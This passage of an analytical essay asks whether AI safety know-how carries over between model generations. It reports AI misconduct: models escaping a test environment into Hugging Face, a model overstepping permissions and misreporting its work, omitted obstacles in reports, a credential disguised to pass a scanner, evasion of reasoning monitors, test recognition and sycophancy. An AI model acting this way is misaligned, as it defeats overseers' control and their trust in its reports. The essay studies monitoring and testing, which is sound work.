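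The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is the strongest case for progress. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says new training techniques made the model more resistant to jailbreaks. But much else changed between the two models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, isolated its systems better, increased monitoring and strengthened its alignment training. GPT-6 Astra therefore benefited from a sudden increase in effort as well as from whatever carried over from earlier models.

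It also had more room to improve. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that GPT-5.6 Sol had been much worse than Anthropic's models at avoiding destructive actions and resisting instructions planted in the material it reads. A company that is behind can catch up through cross-firm spillover, by adopting methods its rivals already use.

By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out simulated supply-chain attacks without authorisation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In a supply-chain attack, the intruder tampers with software that the target depends on.

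A more capable model is also better at completing an attack once it has begun one. If GPT-5.6 Sol attempted attacks just as often as the more capable model but usually failed, the rise in completed attacks would reflect greater skill rather than less effective safety training.

All of these are results for finished or nearly finished models, so they reveal neither a better start nor faster improvement.

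*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), an outside study of several companies' models, found no general improvement. It put eight releases from four model families through the same harm test in two phases and compared how often attacks succeeded.

| Family | Developer | Change in attack success | Risk compared with the other families, both phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | +10% | Lowest |
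| GPT | OpenAI | +8% | In between |
| Qwen | Alibaba | −5% | In between |
| Pixtral | Mistral | −7% | Highest |

The GPT figure combines two opposite changes. Text-only attacks succeeded 4 percent less often, while multimodal attacks, which combine text with other material such as images, succeeded 18 percent more often. This roughly fits the idea that OpenAI's experience with text carried over but did not extend fully to images, although the company may also have made the newer model more willing to discuss images in general.

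Claude, the safest family, got worse, and Pixtral, the riskiest, got better. With only two measurements per family, chance alone tends to produce this pattern, because an unusually good or bad first result is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one. The order of the families is more informative than the changes. Claude was still the safest in the second phase and Pixtral still the riskiest, so something about each developer lasted from one release to the next. It could be accumulated know-how, but a constant level of effort would look the same, just as good management can look like carry-over in a chip factory.

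The evidence from Google's open Gemma models is no clearer. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports both increases and decreases in safety between generations, but it includes too few repeated runs to establish any single difference.

### The model OpenAI held back

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a successor that behaved worse. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model went beyond the tasks it had permission to do, without checking back, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did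 worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name.

Conditions strongly favored carry-over from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.1. Astra was less than a month old, the company had the same staff available, and the update appears modest from its version number. If the old safety methods had been enough, GPT-6.1 should have behaved about as well as Astra.

One explanation is that OpenAI was trying to fix a different problem. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the new model had improved on "model laziness", or giving up when a task becomes hard. A model that has learned to keep going after an obstacle may also keep going when the obstacle is a missing permission. Jain described the choice as a trade-off. The equivalent in chip manufacturing is changing one module of a working process and finding that the existing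 modules behave differently alongside it.

OpenAI's ability to detect the problem did carry over. Its tests caught the problem before release, and some of that ability must have come from earlier models. Good tests measure how far a model is from the standard, but do not by themselves bring it closer. GPT-6.1's behaviour is evidence that the model did not get a better start from earlier ones. The speed of improvement is unknown because OpenAI has not published the hours it spent.

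OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company briefly paused training of its most capable systems during that time, so the repair may have taken less than seven weeks of work. The repair also seems to have been incomplete. According to OpenAI's summary of its tests, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model matches GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment but is more likely to omit known obstacles when it reports its work. Candour with users was one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 had fallen short.

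The same commentary argues that unchanged scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the challenge grows and tests become more misleading as models become more capable. That is plausible, but keeping a more capable model at the same failure rate may depend on much work carried over from earlier models. Without a version of GPT-6.2 built without that work, one cannot tell whether OpenAI's experience helped very little or was all that prevented a much worse result.

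GPT-6.1 also shows that release histories leave out the models developers withhold. Suppose a developer's new models have failure rates anywhere between 1 and 5 percent, with no tendency to improve, and it releases only those below 3 percent. Its published record will never show a rate above 3 percent, however little it has learned. TSMC's choice of production dates creates a similar problem in its charts. The public learned of GPT-6.1 because OpenAI had already planned its release, but may never hear of a model that fails earlier.

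### Newcomers and established developers

If safety experience carries over and stays inside the company, a developer's first models should be less safe than those an experienced rival releases at the same time. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* comes closest to such a comparison. Pixtral, made by Mistral, which was founded in 2023, was the riskiest model family in both phases of the study. Models from OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, were safer.

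The comparison is confounded because Mistral publishes Pixtral's weights. Anyone can run the model without a classifier or other outside protection, so the company has less reason to build any. The UK AI Security Institute finds that models with published weights are particularly hard to safeguard. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, puts the difference at about 15-fold. Mistral may also have wanted a model that refuses fewer requests. An experienced company with the same priorities could have produced similar results.

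The Institute has better evidence on effort, because it has also compared different kinds of request within the same model, where the developer, its staff and its experience are all the same. A model can be much harder to break for biological misuse than for other prohibited requests, and Davies gives times of 5 hours for the former and 10 minutes for the latter. Companies have concentrated their strongest safeguards on biology. Part of the 30-fold gap arises because strict safeguards against biological misuse block fewer legitimate uses. The rest reflects what the company chose to work on, and suggests that know-how from one field does not protect another unless somebody applies it there.

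Safeguards differ about as much between companies as they do within one company. Some recent models could be broken with simple, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. The Institute attributes this mostly to how much each company spent on defences, in money and other resources, and which models it chose to give the best ones. If effort and priorities can produce a 30-fold gap inside one company, a gap of that size between a newcomer and an established developer is not evidence that experience made the difference.

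The Institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack and found that general capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). This is compatible with the close link that Ren and colleagues found between capability and MT-Bench scores, because MT-Bench rewards helpful answers, which a more capable model gives anyway, while a company has to build resistance to a determined attacker deliberately. A newcomer with a very capable first model therefore doesn't automatically get strong safeguards.

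A newcomer could quickly learn safety methods from other developers. Anthropic has published the design of its classifiers, and the makers of new memory chips likewise drew on what established firms had learned. If a newcomer adopted such methods and matched its rivals, this would show that the incumbents' private lead was small, but it wouldn't show that experience was worthless.

Anthropic's history shows how hard it is to define a newcomer. The company is about six years younger than OpenAI, yet Claude was safer than GPT in both phases of the harm test. This does not prove that priorities matter more than experience, because Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and brought what they had learned there about training and testing language models. A study that measured experience by a company's age, or by the number of models it had released, would have counted that earlier experience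 as zero.

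## Tests, monitoring and interpretability tools in successive models

OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra by testing it before release. Developers also look for faults by monitoring what a model does in use and by examining its internal activity. All of these tools can become less useful when a new model arrives, even if nobody has changed them.

### Tests that models stop failing

Developers can easily run the same test scenarios on every new model, but a test becomes less informative once models almost never fail it, a problem known as saturation. This can happen in a single generation. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Without the released product's safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

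A score of zero does not rule out rare failures. A model that oversteps in 1 percent of runs has about a one in twenty chance of completing 300 runs without overstepping. A model may also behave differently in related situations. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, GPT-6 Astra carried out more unauthorised attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI based its test on one incident and strengthened its alignment training after the same incident, so GPT-6 Astra may have improved mainly in situations of that kind.

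A saturated test can no longer measure progress, but it can still reveal a regression. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes such a check, in which the company tried jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on GPT-6 Astra. Old attacks remain useful for this purpose indefinitely, but a good result does not show that a model resists new ones.

### Models that recognise tests

A test also becomes less reliable if the model recognises it and behaves better as a result. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that measured evaluation awareness had risen from 2 to 20.6 percent during one experimental training run. A test can therefore become less reliable during the training of a single model.

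Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of scenarios when it does not recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises the test in 2 percent of scenarios, its measured failure rate is 9.8 percent. If it recognises the test in 20.6 percent, the rate is 7.9 percent, about a fifth lower, even though its behaviour has not improved. Test awareness on that scale could not explain a failure rate that drops by nine tenths. But researchers usually count awareness from what a model writes in its reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there.

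*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes to examine the internal activity of six open-weight models with between 7 and 49 billion weights. In every model, a probe could partly distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. The AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example (here, a test prompt) above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result shows that the models' internal activity differs between the two kinds of prompt, though this may partly reflect different wording. It is not comparable with the 20.6 percent because it doesn't measure how often the models act on the difference.

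*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could identify alignment tests and often understood their precise purpose. Awareness of being tested need not rise with every release, since Anthropic reduced it in Claude Opus 4.5 by removing one dataset. But a developer still has to measure it in each new model before comparing that model's test scores with its predecessor's.

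Developers can make tests harder for models to recognise by basing them on real work. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can reuse such a collection as long as staff keep giving new models similar work, but the old tasks become less representative as models take on longer jobs.

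### The fault that GPT-4o's tests left out

Inherited tests can also work as designed and still miss a new fault. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively agreeable. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

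OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company did not catch the sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) in its GPT-4o update earlier. OpenAI had already made five major changes to the model's personality and helpfulness. Results from its standard behaviour tests generally looked good. Its safety tests, which could block a release, focused on harm by malicious users. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy.

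OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial was badly suited to finding the fault because it partly measured how often users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and the update had added the same kind of feedback as a reward in training. A model that learns to please users will tend to do well on that measure.

OpenAI believes that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone combined to weaken the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The test results for each change therefore did not carry over to the combination, much as old and new steps in a chip process can interact badly.

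Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the results from users were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. The episode is evidence for trusting experienced judgement over inherited tests, but it is weaker evidence than it seems in hindsight, because OpenAI does not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless.

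### Automated auditors

Developers can use an automated auditing tool such as Petri, which Anthropic released as open source in 2025, to reuse a procedure for finding faults without reusing fixed questions. A researcher describes a situation to investigate, and an auditor model acts it out with the model under test, playing the user and inventing the results of any tools. Another model reads the conversation and scores it for signs of misbehaviour. The researcher can run the same audit on many companies' models by changing only the model under test.

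The auditor has to improve as the models it examines improve. A weak auditor may fail to follow what the model is doing, or may invent implausible situations that a capable model can recognise as tests. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reused its automated attack procedure but ran new rounds with its latest attacking models.

Replacing the auditor makes results from different years hard to compare. Suppose the old auditor's attacks succeeded against the old model 20 percent of the time, and the new auditor's attacks succeed against the new model 20 percent of the time. Although the rates are the same, the new model is much more resistant if the new auditor's attacks would have succeeded against the old model 40 percent of the time. The developer can find this out only by keeping the old model and testing it with the new auditor.

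### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A developer can have a second model read that text and flag signs of deception or other misbehaviour. Because this monitor reads ordinary language, the developer can use the same one on a new model without access to the new model's internal activity. It seems the easiest of these tools to carry over, but its usefulness depends on the new model writing down the reasoning that would reveal misbehaviour.

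In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

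OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade the monitor. It found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. The results therefore show that a model of this kind could evade the monitor, but not that it tends to do so in ordinary use. They still weaken other evidence about the model. If the monitor in the Codex simulation relied on written reasoning, flags may have fallen partly because it missed more cases. The model's actions are also visible, so missed cases probably do not explain the whole fall.

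Some researchers had expected this problem. Gizmodo notes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile". OpenAI now says it needs ways to audit alignment that do not depend on the chain of thought.

### From single actions to whole runs

OpenAI's long-running model, which had disguised a credential to get past a scanner, exposed a different weakness. The company's existing controls judged each action separately. They blocked prohibited actions and asked the user to approve sensitive ones.

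The monitor that OpenAI added to follow whole runs can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the work continue. The first version was deliberately cautious and interrupted people too often, so the company has continued to adjust it. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored limited access.

Engineers checked the new safeguards by replaying past incidents, which is a good way to reuse old failures. But the model does not always repeat the same behaviour, and the engineers could not reconstruct every environment perfectly. One miss that OpenAI rated as low in severity was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it could run. A rating based on what happened may understate what a later model could do with the same opportunity.

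The approach seems to have carried over. OpenAI says it monitors whole runs of GPT-6 Astra internally, and it extended similar monitoring to all outside use in which the model operates tools, although this takes a significant amount of computing.

### Probes on updated models

A probe uses a model's internal representations rather than its written output. At each layer, a language model represents its input as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers set these weights by training the probe on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, so the weights depend on what those particular numbers represent.

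In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four models that had completed only their initial training. He applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat version, and a version trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The table compares the AUC of each reused probe with that of a probe trained on the successor, for separating harmful from harmless requests.

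| Original model | Probe on original | Reasoning version, reused probe | Reasoning version, new probe | Chat version, reused probe | Chat version, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

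The reused probes did about as well on the successors as on the original models. New probes did slightly better in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033, because the successors were easier to read. Training had rotated the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests by 17 to 35 degrees. But a probe measures activity along only one direction, so some of the rotation probably didn't affect its scores.

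The reused probes still ranked requests well, but their thresholds transferred badly. When Tsatsos tested them on harmless requests that sound dangerous, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent at the default threshold on the original models and 38 to 68 percent on the reasoning versions. A developer would need new labelled examples to reset the threshold, so reuse saves only part of the work.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested four kinds of probe on two models after routine updates. When a model's weights were stored less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run, the probes' AUC fell by at least 0.05 in only 0.8 to 3.3 percent of cases, depending on the method. After fine-tuning, it fell at least that much in 43 to 54 percent of cases, and about one case in seven ended below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable.

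Duan's results are less favourable than Tsatsos's largely because they cover more kinds of probe. Tsatsos trained his probes on XSTest, a set of harmful requests and harmless ones with similar wording. Duan also trained probes on XSTest, and they were the most stable of his four kinds, with large falls in 8 percent of cases, compared with 57 percent for probes that detect personal information.

A probe's performance in use can fall more than a small change in AUC suggests. For Duan's harmfulness probes, the median fall in AUC was only 0.024, but at a threshold that gives false alarms on 1 percent of harmless prompts, the median probe caught 10 percentage points fewer of the harmful ones.

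The underlying information usually survived. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models typically recovered about 98 percent of the lost performance. He also found a repair that needs no labels, which runs the same prompts through the old and new models, calculates how the activations have shifted, and converts the new activations into a form that works with the old probe. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though his criterion was lenient: a probe had only to regain half the lost AUC or exceed 0.70. But personal-information probes, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15, returned to 0.853–0.861, close to their original 0.855.

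### Probes on unrelated models

Tsatsos and Duan both worked with modified versions of one model. In a successor trained from scratch, the activations have new meanings, so an ordinary probe trained on the old model should fail. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) confirmed this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The two models have the same number of layers and activation vectors of the same length, but probes moved between them did no better than chance.

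Bakker and Louizos avoided the problem by using reference examples, which they call anchors. They run the same few hundred examples through each model and describe any new text by how closely the model's activity on it resembles its activity on each example. A probe trained on these similarities in one model can work on another without new labels. The table gives its AUC for detecting unsafe answers to two sets of prompts.

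| Model under test | BeaverTails prompts | Toxic-chat prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Same model as in training | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| Other models in the main group | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.630 | 0.726 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 | 0.669 |

The last three models come from families that Bakker and Louizos did not use to develop or select the probes. The low BeaverTails figures for these models are imprecise because only 1.0 to 4.8 percent of their answers were unsafe, or roughly 2 to 10 answers in a test set of 200 prompts. As new models become safer, a developer has fewer failures for checking whether its old detectors still work.

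A probe trained on another model scored only 0.524 when used to predict whether GPT-OSS-20B would solve a mathematics problem. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself scored about 0.785, so the model contained relevant information that the transferred probe did not detect.

In at least one case, probes transferred well from a small model to a larger one but barely worked in the other direction. A probe trained on the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama scored 0.948 on the 70-billion version, compared with 0.960 for the larger model's own probe. Small to large is the usual direction between generations, but this test used general-knowledge questions, and probes for those probably transfer more easily than probes for deception.

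### Sparse autoencoders

A probe tests for one property that researchers have already chosen, while a sparse autoencoder can help them find others. It converts a model's list of numbers into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. For example, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders that turn 1,152 numbers into 16,384 to 262,144 features. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the original numbers from a few active features. Researchers then examine the texts that activate each feature and try to label it.

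An autoencoder trained on one model often works on a modified version of that model. Tsatsos cites a 2024 experiment in which an autoencoder trained on the original Mistral-7B preserved 98.85 percent of the chat version's performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01 percent for one trained on the chat version itself. The same method failed on an early Gemma model. He also cites a 2026 study of three model families in which reconstruction was 7 to 8 percent worse on chat versions, and familiar features activated in different patterns. When those patterns change, an autoencoder may still reconstruct the activity tolerably well while some of its feature labels become misleading.

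Pruning a model can also do little harm. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) removed half the weights of a small Gemma 3 model. The share of activity that the original autoencoder failed to reconstruct rose from 1.1 percent to 2.4 percent with one pruning method and to 7.7 percent with a cruder one.

*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to move autoencoders from smaller to larger models of the same family. The method calculates a mapping between the two models' internal activity and uses it to convert the autoencoder. The converted autoencoder was clearly worse than one trained on the larger model, but using it as a starting point for further training reduced the computing needed to reach high accuracy by 30 to 50 percent, including the computing used for the mapping. That saving was measured on very small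 models, with 70 and 160 million weights, and it disappears for small autoencoders because the mapping takes too much computing.

Before further training, a converted autoencoder can detect only the part of the larger model's activity that corresponds to the smaller model's. It could therefore miss concepts that only the new, larger model has, which may be the ones a safety researcher most needs to find. Chen and colleagues found that features linked to sentence structure transferred fairly reliably, while those linked to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly.

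Two autoencoders can divide the same activity into different features, so a developer who retrains one may have to label many of its features again. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compared runs with different random starting points by using one run's features to rebuild another's graph of how features influence each other. Matching features one to one reproduced 22 percent of the graph, by a measure based on squared strength. Representing each feature as a combination of up to 32 features from the other run raised this to 57 percent.

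An old autoencoder is useful for measuring change because it stays the same. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies one autoencoder to a model at successive points in its training and records which features become more or less active. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found in a similar comparison that fine-tuning on mathematics mainly affected a small subset of features. Such comparisons can show researchers which parts of a model to re-examine, but they miss changes that the old features don't capture.

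### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that researchers add or adjust to change its behaviour. They often calculate it by subtracting the average activity on one kind of text from the average on another. An auditor could use one to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested, then check whether it behaves worse.

These vectors often work on related models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) took vectors that improve performance in mathematics and swapped them among the original, chat and mathematics versions of the same models. In most cases, the swapped vectors produced part of the improvement that a model's own vectors gave. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved vectors from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion, and most had similar effects to the originals.

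A tool can transfer well on average and still fail completely in some cases. Chen and colleagues took vectors that change the language of a model's answers and transferred them between two sizes of Gemma 2. The transferred vectors worked nearly as well as the receiving model's own for some languages and hardly at all for others, and they worked better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

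*Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) tested transfer between much less similar models, from a Llama language model to models that generate images and video. After researchers aligned the models' internal activity, the transferred safety directions reduced unsafe output. This is encouraging for preventing known harms, but a direction that reduces unsafe images doesn't help an auditor discover a new kind of fault.

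Steering vectors and probes are also easy to replace. Chen and colleagues calculated each language vector from 100 pairs of examples, and Tsatsos trained his probes on at most 450 prompts. Reuse saves the most for autoencoders, which take a lot of compute to train, but they need further training when moved to a larger model. For probes, reuse mainly saves labelling work, and this saving could be substantial for rare behaviour such as deception.

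### Objects, methods and skill

The chip industry's distinction between a mask and the skill of making masks also applies to these instruments. A developer may reuse an object, such as a trained probe, or only the method for building a new one. Sometimes neither is enough, and the developer relies on the skill its staff gained on earlier models.

| What transferred | Instruments |
|---|---|
| The object | Old jailbreaks as checks for relapse; many probes, autoencoders and steering vectors on modified versions of a model; reasoning monitors, though they became less informative on GPT-6 Astra |
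| The method | Turning incidents into tests; automated auditing with newer attackers; monitoring whole runs; retraining probes and autoencoders |
| Only the staff's skill | Noticing a fault that no existing test measures, as some of GPT-4o's testers did |

Most of the evidence for reusing trained interpretability tools concerns modified versions or different sizes of one model. In chip terms, this is closer to transfer within a generation than between generations. The anchored probes come closest to testing a real change of generation, and their results range from almost no loss to little better than guessing. Methods have a better record than trained tools because developers can adapt them to each model, but each adaptation requires new labels, computing and checks.

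Staff can turn their skill into tests and other tools for use on later models. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. Testers no longer have to rely on instinct to notice that fault, but these tests, like any others, can saturate or become recognisable to models.
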